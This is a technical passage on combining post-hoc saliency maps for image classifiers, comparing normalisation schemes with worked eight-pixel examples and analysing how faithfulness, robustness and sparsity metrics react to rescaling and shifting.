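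Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, combined ten methods and hid the 20 most important patches of each image. The simple average did worse than the best single explanation, scoring 0.37 against 0.34 on ImageNet and 0.57 against 0.52 on images of skin lesions (lower is better). It did better on some measures of robustness to noise. Simple averaging has a formal guarantee, although Xu and colleagues class it as a heuristic without one. The guarantee is about the typical explanation, so it doesn't cover their comparison with the best one. They don't report how they scaled the maps before averaging, so a mismatch in scale could explain some of the shortfall.

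The barley experiments of Tětková and colleagues also allow a comparison with the typical member. They averaged the maps from 13 methods after forcing every map's scores into the same bell-shaped distribution. The table gives results for maps that average the three colour channels, and higher is better. The averages over the 13 members are calculated from their published scores.

| Defect and test | Average member | Best member | Mean map |
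|---|---|---|---|
| Fungal disease, removing pixels | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fungal disease, removing segments | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Missing skin, removing pixels | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Missing skin, removing segments | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The mean map never beats the best member, but it scores well above the typical one in three of the four rows. When Tětková and colleagues combined all their quality measures into one ranking, the mean map came ninth of 14 for the fungal disease and seventh for missing skin. They suspect that the ranking understates the mean map's quality, because they had to fill in some missing scores.

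In the third row, the mean map scores worse than its typical member, even though Tětková and colleagues justify ensembles by saying that an average can never be worse than its participants are on average. The two results are compatible because the guarantee is about squared distance from a true map, while the pixel-removal score depends only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels, which averaging is not guaranteed to improve.

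## What does each normalisation do to a map?

The usual normalisations all have the same form. Each subtracts one number, $a$, from every score in a map and divides the result by another, $b$:

$$\tilde{\phi}_j = \frac{\phi_j - a}{b}, \qquad b > 0.$$

Because $b$ is positive, the order of the pixels within the map stays the same. The choice of $a$ determines which score becomes zero, and the choice of $b$ determines how much the map counts in an average. For a map with $N$ pixels, the options are:

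| Normalisation | Subtract ($a$) | Divide by ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | smallest score | largest score minus smallest score |
| Largest absolute value | 0 | $\max_j \lvert\phi_j\rvert$ |
| L1 norm | 0 | $\sum_j \lvert\phi_j\rvert$ |
| L2 norm | 0 | $\sqrt{\sum_j \phi_j^2}$ |
| Standardisation | mean, $\mu$ | standard deviation, $\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (\phi_j-\mu)^2}$ |
| Second-moment scaling | 0 | root mean square, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \phi_j^2}$ |
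| Median-IQR scaling | median | interquartile range, $Q_3 - Q_1$ |

For maps on the same grid, L2 normalisation and second-moment scaling produce ensemble maps that differ only by a constant factor. This is because the L2 norm is the root mean square multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, and $N$ is the same for every map.

### Scaling by the extremes

Min-max normalisation sends the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. Software can draw the result directly, and the subtraction removes any offset that a method adds to all its scores, such as the average class probability in a RISE map. But two pixels out of perhaps 50,000 set the scale for all the others.

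In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when one of those two pixels is unusual. They located objects by drawing a box around the part of a class activation map that exceeds a threshold. Before any clipping, these maps usually have some negative scores, and in a fair number of images the lowest score is far below the rest. Suppose a map runs from −0.1 to 0.4. Min-max sends a score of 0 to 0.2 and a score of 0.2 to 0.6. If one dark patch lowers the minimum to −0.6, the same two scores become 0.6 and 0.8. The background is much brighter, and the gap between the two scores has halved.

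Kim and colleagues applied one threshold to every image, so the brighter background often made the box take in nearly the whole picture. On photographs of birds, dividing by the maximum without subtracting anything raised the localisation score of ordinary class activation maps from 61.1 to 62.4, and that of Hide-and-Seek, a variant that hides random patches during training, from 60.6 to 65.4. One of the other variants did slightly better with min-max. In an average of several maps, the brightening does no harm, because it raises every pixel equally, but the narrower gaps halve the map's influence on the order of the pixels.

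An unusually high maximum also narrows the gaps between the other values. One remedy is to replace the maximum with the 90th percentile, but on the bird photographs this scored 60.2 for ordinary class activation maps, worse than plain min-max. Kim and colleagues instead replaced the minimum with a percentile, which scored 64.3. These scores measure how well a map outlines an object, not how faithful it is to the model, but they do show that one stray pixel can spoil a min-max map.

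Min-max can also turn a score of zero into almost any value from 0 to 1. In the eight-pixel example, the gradient map A runs from −0.03 to 0.03, so its zeros become 0.5, while the zeros in the activation map B stay at 0. *Does Explainability Transfer?* avoids this by taking absolute values before applying min-max. The zeros in A then stay at 0, but pixel 8, which had the most negative score, ties with pixel 3 for the highest.

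Min-max discards nearly all the information when there are very few values. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* notes that when an ensemble contains models for only two types of brain scan, min-max turns the smaller of their two weights into about 0 and the larger into about 1. Weights of 0.49 and 0.51 would therefore give the same result as 0.01 and 0.99.

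Dividing by the largest absolute value keeps zeros at zero, preserves signs and puts every score between −1 and 1. scikit-learn's *Preprocessing data*, the machine-learning library's user guide, recommends it for sparse data, which consists mostly of zeros. The scale still depends on a single extreme pixel. This method also scales signed maps differently from min-max. A has a range of 0.06 but a largest absolute value of 0.03, so its scores vary twice as much as they would after min-max. For B, whose lowest score is 0, and for most Grad-CAM maps, the two normalisations give identical results.

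### Scaling by the total

L1 normalisation divides each map by the sum of its absolute scores, so every map has the same absolute total. Rieger and Hansen's scaling does this for maps without negative scores. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, applies signed L1 normalisation before combining methods such as SHAP and LIME. The stated reason is to make scores comparable despite differences in scale or sparsity. L1 normalisation removes differences in scale, but a sparser map has the same total spread over fewer features, so its nonzero scores are larger on average and carry more weight in the combined explanation.

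Two simplified maps of a 224 × 224 image show how large the effect can be. The dense map gives the same positive score to half of the pixels and zero to the rest. The sparse map gives the same positive score to only 500 pixels. With standard deviation as the measure of scale, their effective weights in an average are:

| Normalisation | Dense map | Sparse map |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max, or largest absolute value | 83% | 17% |
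| L1 norm | 9% | 91% |
| L2 norm, or second-moment scaling | 42% | 58% |
| Standardisation | 50% | 50% |

Min-max gives both maps a top score of 1, but the dense map reaches it at 25,088 pixels and so contributes far more to the average. Mahlau and Nolde saw this in their ensemble, where Grad-CAM and RISE, which assign high scores to many pixels, contributed more than the other methods after min-max. The L1 norm has the opposite effect, and the L2 norm, which squares the scores, falls between the two.

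Median-IQR scaling is missing from this table because it doesn't work on the sparse map. Over three quarters of that map's scores are zero, so the interquartile range is zero and the scaling would divide by zero.

### The example maps after normalisation

Standardisation gives every map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the maps have equal effective weights as measured by standard deviation. It doesn't change the shape of the distribution, so a map with one extreme pixel still has one extreme pixel afterwards. The formula works for scores with any distribution, although Mahlau and Nolde introduce it with the assumption that a map's scores follow a bell curve. That assumption matters only for interpreting a standardised score of, say, 3 as a rare event.

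Median-IQR scaling replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the interquartile range. The usual reason, given in the documentation for scikit-learn's *RobustScaler*, is that outliers can distort the mean and variance but barely affect the median and quartiles. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues adopted this scaling for saliency maps for the same reason.

The next table shows the effect of four normalisations on map A (gradients), map B (activations) and map C (a sparse map from a local surrogate model). The quartiles are linearly interpolated between neighbouring scores.

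| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Min-max** | | | | | | | | |
| A | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0 |
| **Standardisation** | | | | | | | | |
| A | 1.07 | −0.53 | 1.60 | 0 | −1.07 | 0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
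| B | −1.08 | −0.72 | −0.36 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 1.08 | −0.36 | −1.08 |
| C | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.40 | 2.65 | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| Mean | −0.14 | −0.54 | 0.28 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 0.40 | −0.23 | −1.03 |
| **Second-moment scaling** | | | | | | | | |
| A | 1.07 | −0.53 | 1.60 | 0 | −1.07 | 0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 1.22 | 1.95 | 1.47 | 0.49 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 2.83 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
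| Mean | 0.36 | −0.09 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.18 | −0.53 |
| **Median-IQR scaling** | | | | | | | | |
| A | 0.80 | −0.40 | 1.20 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | −1.20 |
| B | −0.44 | −0.22 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0 | −0.44 |
| C | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 71.60 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| Mean | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.27 | 24.09 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.68 |

In the raw mean, pixel 5 ranked first because it was B's favourite. After standardisation, pixel 4 ranks first and pixel 5 drops to fourth. Pixel 4 holds nearly all of C's total score and is third in B, so it does well as soon as C has a real say. The other three normalisations also put pixel 4 first, but they disagree about the rest. The effective weights explain most of the disagreement:

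| Normalisation | A | B | C | Pixels in order of their mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 89.8% | 9.5% | 5, 6, 4, 3, 7, 2, 1, 8 |
| Min-max | 31.5% | 35.2% | 33.3% | 4, 6, 3, 5, 1, 7, 2, 8 |
| Largest absolute value | 48.0% | 26.8% | 25.3% | 4, 3, 6, 1, 5, 7, 2, 8 |
| L1 norm | 26.6% | 19.8% | 53.6% | 4, 3 and 6 tied, 5, 1, 7, 2, 8 |
| L2 norm, or second-moment scaling | 38.3% | 26.1% | 35.6% | 4, 3, 6, 1, 5, 7, 2, 8 |
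| Standardisation | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4, 6, 3, 5, 1, 7, 2, 8 |
| Median-IQR scaling | 3.0% | 2.5% | 94.5% | 4, 7, 5, 6, 3, 1, 2, 8 |

B dominates the average without normalisation, and C dominates it even more with median-IQR scaling. The other normalisations all give each map a substantial share of the average. The resulting rankings differ mostly in the order of pixels with similar scores, such as whether pixel 3 or pixel 6 comes second.

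### What a score of zero means

Standardisation and second-moment scaling give the same result for A because its mean is already zero. They give different results for B and C, and which method is preferable depends on what zero means in a saliency map.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) normalises maps for a different purpose. The paper examines a test that scrambles the upper layers of a network and measures how much each method's map changes. To put the maps on a common scale and compare the changes across methods, it divides each map by its root mean square, so that the average squared distance of a score from zero is 1. Zero is a useful reference point because, for plain gradients, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients, a score of zero is the method's estimate that the pixel contributed nothing. The paper rejects the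 standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of a score from the map's mean, because the mean does not correspond to any particular contribution to the prediction.

This choice has a convenient mathematical consequence. If two maps $u$ and $v$ both have a root mean square of 1, the mean squared difference between them is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j (u_j - v_j)^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_j u_j v_j.$$

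After second-moment scaling, two maps that differ only in their unit are at a distance of 0, and two unrelated maps whose scores average about zero are at a distance of about 2. With two maps, the spread in Rieger and Hansen's argument for averaging is a quarter of this distance, so after scaling it measures how much the maps disagree, without being inflated by their units.

The original version of the scrambling test divided each map by its largest absolute value. Binder and colleagues object that a maximum is an unstable statistic. It grows with the number of pixels, whereas the root mean square settles down. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the largest of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the largest of 50,176 about 4.2. The maximum also varies more between maps of the same size, because it depends on the few scores in the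 tail of the distribution. With 50,176 such draws, the maximum would typically vary by about 6% from one set to the next, and the root mean square by about 0.3%.

The objection is weaker for some maps. RISE scores can't exceed 1, so their maximum has a limit. A Grad-CAM map with 14 × 14 cells has only 196 separate values, even after upsampling. For gradient maps with heavy tails, though, the instability is probably worse than the estimate from the bell curve.

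Binder and colleagues also distinguish scaling a map for display from scaling it for comparison. A map for display needs a fixed range and colours that the eye can tell apart, and dividing by the maximum is fine for that. A map for comparison needs meaningful distances between scores. According to the documentation of Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, its second-moment function is not meant for visualisation. If a 224 × 224 map has its entire score on one pixel, that function gives the pixel a value of 224. Both kinds of scaling can be used in turn. Mahlau and Nolde standardise the component maps, average them, and then stretch the finished map to the full colour range.

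### How centring flips signs

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn that subtracting a mean or median can change the sign of a score, and so what it appears to mean. In the raw version of B, pixel 2 has a score of 1, which is weak evidence for the class. After standardisation its score is −0.72, which looks like evidence against. Pixels 1 and 8, which had no effect in the raw map, now have the most negative scores. In a map whose mean is negative, negative scores can become positive. If three pixels score −3, −2 and −1, subtracting the mean of −2 turns the −1 into +1.

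Centring can even make maps appear to agree or disagree when they don't. At pixel 2, the raw scores of A and B have opposite signs, but after standardisation both are negative. At pixel 3, both raw scores are positive, but the standardised scores are 1.60 and −0.36. (A's signs refer to brightness and B's to evidence, so the raw agreement may mean little here, but the same thing happens to maps whose signs share a meaning.) *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which merges explanations from three different types of model, relies on the original signs. It scales a neural network's DeepLIFT scores to a norm of 1 without centring them, then takes an average so that features with strongly conflicting signs lose importance.

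The harm done by a flipped sign depends on the aggregation rule. Under the mean, subtracting a constant from a component map lowers every pixel of the ensemble map by the same amount, so the order of the pixels doesn't change. The flipped signs then mainly affect how the map looks, if its colours distinguish positive from negative scores. They can do more harm when the rule takes the largest absolute value. In the standardised B, the blank pixels 1 and 8 have an absolute value of 1.08, while pixel 4, which ranks third in the original map, has only 0.72. The rule would therefore treat the blank pixels as more important than pixel 4.

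Centring also removes the zeros from a sparse map. C starts with four pixels at zero, and standardisation moves all four to −0.40. The scikit-learn documentation calls centring sparse data "rarely a sensible thing to do", partly because it destroys this structure and partly because storing the new non-zero numbers takes a lot of memory. An ordinary saliency map is small enough that memory isn't a problem, but losing the structure still is.

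The argument for measuring from zero has limits, however, because zero doesn't mean "no contribution" in every map. Grad-CAM assigns zero both to pixels without effect and to pixels that count against the class. A plain gradient can be near zero even at an important feature. RISE is the most awkward case, because its irrelevant pixels don't score zero at all. Suppose the scores of a RISE map have a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The three statistics are related by

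$$(\text{root mean square})^2 = \sigma^2 + \mu^2,$$

so the root mean square is about 0.311, and almost all of it comes from the offset. After second-moment scaling, the standard deviation of the RISE map is only 0.064. That of a gradient map with a mean of zero is 1, so the gradient map has about 15 times as much influence on the average. Standardisation would give them equal influence. Subtracting the average class probability from the RISE map before scaling it would also work, and would restore the meaning of zero.

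A milder version of this problem affects any map without negative scores. The squared distance between B and C is 1.11 after second-moment scaling, well below the value of 2 for unrelated maps, and 1.45 after standardisation. Part of their apparent similarity after second-moment scaling comes from both being non-negative. Binder and colleagues' reasoning therefore fits signed maps best, and becomes less convincing as an ensemble includes more non-negative maps, such as B, C and RISE.

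### Why resistance to outliers can backfire

A statistic is resistant to outliers if changing a few scores, however drastically, barely affects it. The interquartile range is resistant because it depends only on the middle half of the scores. If C's peak were 9 instead of 0.9, its interquartile range would still be 0.0125, while its standard deviation would be about ten times larger.

This keeps the outlier from affecting the divisor, but it puts no upper limit on the outlier's own score. When the peak rises from 0.9 to 9, its score after median-IQR scaling rises from 72 to 720. Under standardisation it stays at 2.65, because a larger peak also increases the standard deviation. No standardised score in a map of $N$ pixels can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight pixels.

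Resistance to extreme values is useful in ordinary data preparation, where an extreme sensor reading may well be an error and shouldn't set the scale for the other readings. In a saliency map, however, the rare large scores are often the explanation itself. If a method marks only an object that covers 10% of the image, all of its signal lies outside the middle half of the scores. The interquartile range then measures how much the background varies, and dividing by it turns every score into a multiple of that variation.

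As a result, C's top score becomes 71.6, compared with 1.33 for B and 1.20 for A. Even C's trivial score of 0.02 at pixel 7 becomes 1.20, equal to A's maximum, which lifts pixel 7 to second place in the mean. A map can have a clean background for reasons unrelated to accuracy, which weakens the case for favouring such maps as less noisy. LIME, for example, can limit its linear model to a handful of superpixels and give all the others a score of exactly zero.

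The method also becomes unstable as the background approaches zero. If C's three small scores were ten times smaller (0.001, 0.001 and 0.002), the interquartile range would be 0.00125 and the peak would score 720, although the explanation would have hardly changed. If the three scores were exactly zero, the interquartile range would be zero and the division would fail. A map without negative scores fails this way once about three quarters of its pixels are zero. iGOS++ maps are obvious candidates for this failure because the method assigns zero to many pixels.

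Some software hides the failure. In scikit-learn, a helper function replaces a scale of almost exactly zero with 1. If this rule were applied to C's interquartile range, the peak would climb to 72, 720 and beyond as the small scores shrank, then drop abruptly to 0.9 when they reached zero. No error message would appear, and the map's influence would once again depend on its original unit.

Median-IQR scaling works well for maps A and B, because their scores vary across the whole image. Problems arise when such maps are mixed with sparse ones. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues, whose ensemble mixed the two, found that median-IQR scaling produced the sparsest combined maps but also the least robust ones. Replacing scores with ranks, as Xu and colleagues do in their voting methods, avoids using a divisor but discards the scores' magnitudes.

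### Which scores go into the statistics

Every formula above calculates its mean, range or quartiles from a set of scores. In the eight-pixel example and in Mahlau and Nolde's experiments, those scores come from a single map. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues instead calculate one set of statistics per method, from that method's maps of all the images in the dataset.

Suppose a gradient method produces maps for two images, with means of zero and root mean squares of 0.02 and 0.002. Scaling each map separately brings both root mean squares to 1. Scaling by the root mean square of the two maps together, about 0.0142, brings them to 1.41 and 0.14. If a second method's maps have a root mean square of 1 for both images, the gradient method has an effective weight of 58% in the first ensemble map and 12% in the second. Scaling by dataset statistics balances the methods over the whole collection but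 can leave them unbalanced for any one image.

Whether a normalisation should preserve differences in size between maps depends on why the maps differ. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in the model's output, so a map can be small because the image changed the output very little. Scaling each map separately would discard this information. A gradient of a probability, by contrast, can be tiny just because the model is nearly certain. Normalising with dataset statistics would then give the gradient method the least weight in explaining the model's most confident predictions, for no good reason.

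Dataset statistics also make each explanation depend on other images. Adding an unusual image to the dataset can change the ensemble map of every other image, and explaining a single image requires stored statistics. Dataset statistics do offer some protection against dividing by a number close to zero, because a nearly flat map isn't divided by its own statistics. Subtracting the dataset's mean doesn't bring the mean of an individual map to zero, so one image may end up with mostly positive scores and another with mostly negative ones.

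The statistics can also be computed over part of a map. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies min-max separately to each column of a matrix of scores that links the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. The paper says this "preserves the geometry of the original attribution map". That is true within a column but not between columns, because a column with scores of 0.001 and 0.002 and a column with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both become 0 and 1.

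The same thing can happen to an image by accident. The scaling tools in scikit-learn assume a table with one row per example and one column per feature, and most of them calculate separate statistics for each column. If someone passes a 224 × 224 saliency map directly to the standardisation tool, it standardises each column of pixels with its own mean and standard deviation. A column of empty sky then varies as much as a column through the dog's face. Stacking the maps with one row per image doesn't help, because the tool then standardises each pixel against the same position in the other images. If the subject is usually in the middle of the photographs, this would play down the saliency there.

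If a map has separate scores for red, green and blue, its statistics can also be calculated for each channel or for all three together. Separate statistics would make the channels equally large, even if the model hardly used one of them. Dividing all three by the same number keeps their relative sizes. In Quantus, users can set the axes over which the functions calculate their statistics.

### Two formulas with the same name

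These choices explain why "second-moment scaling" refers to two different formulas. Binder and colleagues divide a map by its own root mean square. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues also leave the scores uncentred, but they estimate the second moment with a standard deviation. They take the standard deviation of each colour channel across the whole dataset and divide by the average over the channels:

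$$b_{\text{Binder}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \phi_j^2}, \qquad b_{\text{NormEnsembleXAI}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{red}} + \sigma_{\text{green}} + \sigma_{\text{blue}}}{3}.$$

The two divisors are equal if three conditions hold. The scores must have a mean of zero, so that their standard deviation equals their root mean square. There must be only one channel, or all channels must have the same standard deviation. The map must also have the same scale as the method's maps in general, so that statistics from one image match those from all images.

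How the channels are combined usually matters least. If three channels have means of zero and standard deviations of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the average standard deviation is 0.0200 and the root mean square over all three channels is 0.0216, a difference of 8%. A nonzero mean can matter far more, because it raises the root mean square but not the standard deviation. For B, the root mean square is 4.09 and the standard deviation is 2.78, so its top score is 1.95 under Binder and colleagues' formula and 2.87 with the standard deviation. For the RISE map with an offset of about 0.3, the two divisors differ by a factor of about 15.

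The NormEnsembleXAI version divides by the standard deviation, which ignores the offset, so it avoids the problem with RISE. It subtracts nothing, so it doesn't flip signs either. But Binder and colleagues introduced the scaling to measure distance from zero, which the standard deviation doesn't do. Apart from the treatment of channels, standardisation uses the same divisor, so the two normalisations give component maps that differ only by a constant. That constant shifts every pixel in the mean map equally, so both normalisations rank the pixels in the same order.

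## How is an ensemble map scored, and which scores depend on scale?

Some quality measures give the same score to two ensemble maps that rank the pixels identically, while others give them different scores. To compare normalisations fairly, we need to know how each measure responds when every pixel value in the finished map is multiplied by a positive number $k$ or shifted by a constant $c$. Both changes are routine, since centring the component maps shifts their mean map, and stretching a finished map to the range from 0 to 1 usually shifts and rescales it.

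### Measures that use only the order of the pixels

Pixel-flipping replaces pixels with a baseline colour, often black, starting with the highest-scoring pixel, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Deletion is practically the same test in larger steps, and Mahlau and Nolde used 1,000 steps per image. Insertion starts from an uninformative image, such as a blurred copy, and restores the real pixels in order of their scores, so a large area is good. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel and counts how often it lies on the object, as marked by a hand-drawn box or outline.

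Multiplying all the scores by $k$ or adding $c$ leaves their order unchanged, so none of these four results changes, as long as the test ranks signed scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, prove this for adding $c$ in the insertion and deletion tests. In their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 aerial images, raising every score by up to half of the map's maximum changed the results by 0.00.

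They consider it right to ignore the multiplier $k$ but wrong to ignore the added constant $c$. If two pixels score 4 and 2, multiplication keeps the first at twice the second. Adding 10 turns them into 14 and 12, which suggests that the pixels matter about equally, yet the test scores stay the same. Their alternative measures the gap at each step between the class probability and the inserted pixels' share of the map's total absolute score. It then subtracts the average gap from the insertion score. For a photograph of a warplane, a noisy variant of Integrated Gradients beat Guided Backpropagation on insertion, by 0.992 to 0.975. Subtracting the average gap reversed the ranking, with Guided Backpropagation at 0.908 and the Integrated Gradients variant at 0.809.

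Walker and colleagues treat the second result as correct because the Guided Backpropagation map is cleaner. A cleaner map is weak evidence, since Selvaraju and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". The new measure also assumes that a score of zero means no contribution, so it would penalise a RISE map for its offset.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, defined a measure that tests the size of the scores as well as their order. It subtracts a random change $I$ from the image $x$, uses the map to predict how far the model's output $f$ will fall, and squares the error:

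$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_j I_j\phi_j - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower values are better. If a map predicts that the output will fall by 0.3 and it does, the error is zero. Multiplying the map by 10 raises the predicted fall to 3 and the squared error to 7.29. Adding $c$ to every score adds $c\sum_j I_j$ to the prediction, so a shift generally changes the error too.

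This makes plain infidelity a poor fit for ensemble maps. Integrated Gradients scores start out in units of the model's output, but after standardisation they don't, and a high infidelity may then reflect nothing more than the wrong unit. Captum's *Metrics*, part of the documentation of a popular explanation library, describes an optional correction. It multiplies the map's predictions by

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_I[p\,d]}{\mathbb{E}_I[p^2]}, \qquad p = \textstyle\sum_j I_j\phi_j, \quad d = f(x) - f(x-I),$$

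which is the factor that brings the predictions closest to the real changes. Multiplying the map by $k$ divides $\beta$ by $k$, so scale cancels out. Unfortunately, so does the sign. If someone reverses every sign in the map, $\beta$ reverses as well, and a map that presents all the evidence for a class as evidence against it gets the same score as the original.

Captum leaves the correction off by default. According to its documentation, the code released by Yeh and colleagues includes the same factor, but their published formula does not. Another evaluation toolkit, attribench, also includes it. Infidelity values from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

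Decker and colleagues also report faithfulness correlation, which replaces the squared error with the correlation between $p$ and $d$. A higher correlation is better, and rescaling the map does not affect it. Adding a constant to every pixel's score has no effect either if each trial changes the same number of pixels and the prediction is the sum of their scores, because every prediction then changes by the same amount.

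### Lipschitz estimates and sensitivity

The usual robustness measures compare the map for an image $x$ with the maps for slightly altered copies $y$. The local Lipschitz estimate is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image:

$$\max_{y}\; \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y)\rVert}{\lVert x - y\rVert}.$$

Average sensitivity is the mean of $\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y)\rVert$ over random copies, and max-sensitivity is the largest value. Low values are good for all three.

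Adding the same constant $c$ to both maps doesn't change the difference between them. Multiplying both maps by $k$ multiplies all three results by $k$, so dividing every saliency score by 1,000 makes any method look 1,000 times more robust. Comparing two normalisations with these measures is therefore unfair if one leaves larger numbers in the finished map.

Captum's max-sensitivity function avoids this by dividing the change in the map by the norm of the original map. That removes the effect of scale but makes the sensitivity depend on any constant added to the map. The map (0, 0, 1, 3) has a norm of 3.16, so a change of size 1 gives a sensitivity of 0.32. Adding 10 to every score raises the norm to 22.1, and the same change then gives 0.045.

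These results hold when $k$ and $c$ are the same for $x$ and $y$, as they are with fixed dataset statistics. A normalisation that calculates its statistics separately for each map can raise or lower the measured robustness. If the altered copy only doubles every score, dividing each map by its own standard deviation removes the difference. An unstable divisor, such as an interquartile range close to zero, can create a large difference between two nearly identical maps.

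Yeh and colleagues show that explanations can become more robust without becoming less faithful. On handwritten digits, applying SmoothGrad to plain gradients reduced max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

### Sparseness as a Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of income, and here it measures inequality among the absolute scores. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest as $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and adding up to $S$,

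$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,(2i - n - 1)}{n\,S}.$$

The index is 0 if all the scores are equal and $(n-1)/n$ if only one pixel has a nonzero score. Higher values mean a sparser map.

For the map (0, 0, 1, 3), the factors $2i - n - 1$ are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The numerator is $1 + 9 = 10$, the denominator is $4 \times 4 = 16$, and $G$ is 0.625. Three changes to the map show how the index behaves:

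- Multiplying by 10 gives (0, 0, 10, 30), with $G = 100/160$, which is still 0.625.
- Adding 1 gives (1, 1, 2, 4), with $G = 10/32$, or 0.3125.
- Subtracting the mean of 1 gives (−1, −1, 0, 2), whose sorted absolute values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so $G = 6/16$, or 0.375.

For scores that are never negative, adding a positive $c$ to every score multiplies the Gini index by $\mu/(\mu + c)$, where $\mu$ is the map's mean. Centring follows no such simple rule, because it makes low scores negative and taking absolute values can then make them large. In the eight-pixel example, the mean of the three standardised maps has an index of 0.40. Stretching that map to run from 0 to 1, as one might for display, lowers the index to 0.33 without changing the pixels' order.

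### The random-logit test

A map for "cat" should differ from a map for "dog". The random-logit test checks this by measuring how similar the maps for the predicted class and another class are. The *Random Logit Metric* in Xplique, another explanation library, uses structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the average level, contrast and pattern of two images. SSIM runs from −1 to 1, and low values are good.

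Adding the same constant to both maps can change the result of this test. If the maps have means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the part of SSIM that compares average levels is roughly $2m_1m_2/(m_1^2 + m_2^2)$. With means of 0.1 and −0.1, it is −1. Adding 1 to both maps changes the means to 1.1 and 0.9 and raises this part to 0.98, although the difference between the maps stays the same. Multiplying both maps by the same factor has no effect, except through small constants that the full formula includes to prevent division by zero. Those constants can affect the result when the maps' values are tiny, unless the software adjusts them to the map's range.

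### The measures side by side

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues chose one measure for each of five properties: pixel-flipping for faithfulness, the local Lipschitz estimate for robustness, the Gini index for complexity, the random-logit test for randomisation and the pointing game for localisation. The table also includes the measures used in other ensemble experiments. Its entries apply when the software scores the signed map unchanged, except for taking absolute values to compute the Gini index.

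| Measure | Better | Effect of multiplying by $k$ | Effect of adding $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping, deletion | lower | none | none |
| Insertion | higher | none | none |
| Pointing game | higher | none | none |
| Infidelity | lower | changes | changes |
| Infidelity with $\beta$ | lower | none | changes |
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | none | none if each trial adds up equally many scores |
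| Local Lipschitz estimate | lower | grows by $k$ | none |
| Average and max-sensitivity | lower | grows by $k$ | none |
| Max-sensitivity in Captum | lower | none | changes |
| Sparseness (Gini index) | higher | none | changes |
| Random-logit test | lower | almost none | changes |

### What evaluation software does to the map first

The table may not describe the numbers that a toolkit prints. Quantus, the library that Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues used, can normalise a map again and then take absolute values before scoring it. Unless the user supplies another function, this second normalisation divides by the largest absolute value. The defaults differ between measures:

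| Measure in Quantus | Normalises again | Takes absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | yes | no |
| Infidelity | no | no |
| Average sensitivity | no | no |
| Sparseness | yes | yes |

The Quantus page on average sensitivity gives conflicting defaults for normalisation. It is off in the function's signature but described as on in the parameter list a few lines later. The signature is more likely to be right, because documentation tools usually copy it from the code.

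The extra division is harmless for the Gini index and for pixel-flipping in Quantus, because neither depends on scale. For a robustness measure, it reverses the two columns of the first table, so the measure depends on offset instead of scale. Suppose the map (0, 0, 1, 3) becomes (0, 0, 2, 3) for a slightly altered image. Without the division, the maps differ by 1, and adding 9 to every score doesn't change this. With the division, they differ by 0.33. Adding 9 before dividing reduces the difference to 0.083, because the largest score is now 12, so a large offset makes the method look robust.

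Ranking pixels by absolute value changes the tests based on order, because adding a constant to every score can then change the ranking. In the eight-pixel example, gradient map A scores pixel 3 at 0.03 and pixel 8 at −0.03, so the two tie for first place by absolute value. Adding 0.03 to every score keeps pixel 3 first but moves pixel 8 to last. Ranking by absolute value is especially risky for a centred ensemble map, because a blank background can have strongly negative scores, and pixel-flipping would then remove it early.

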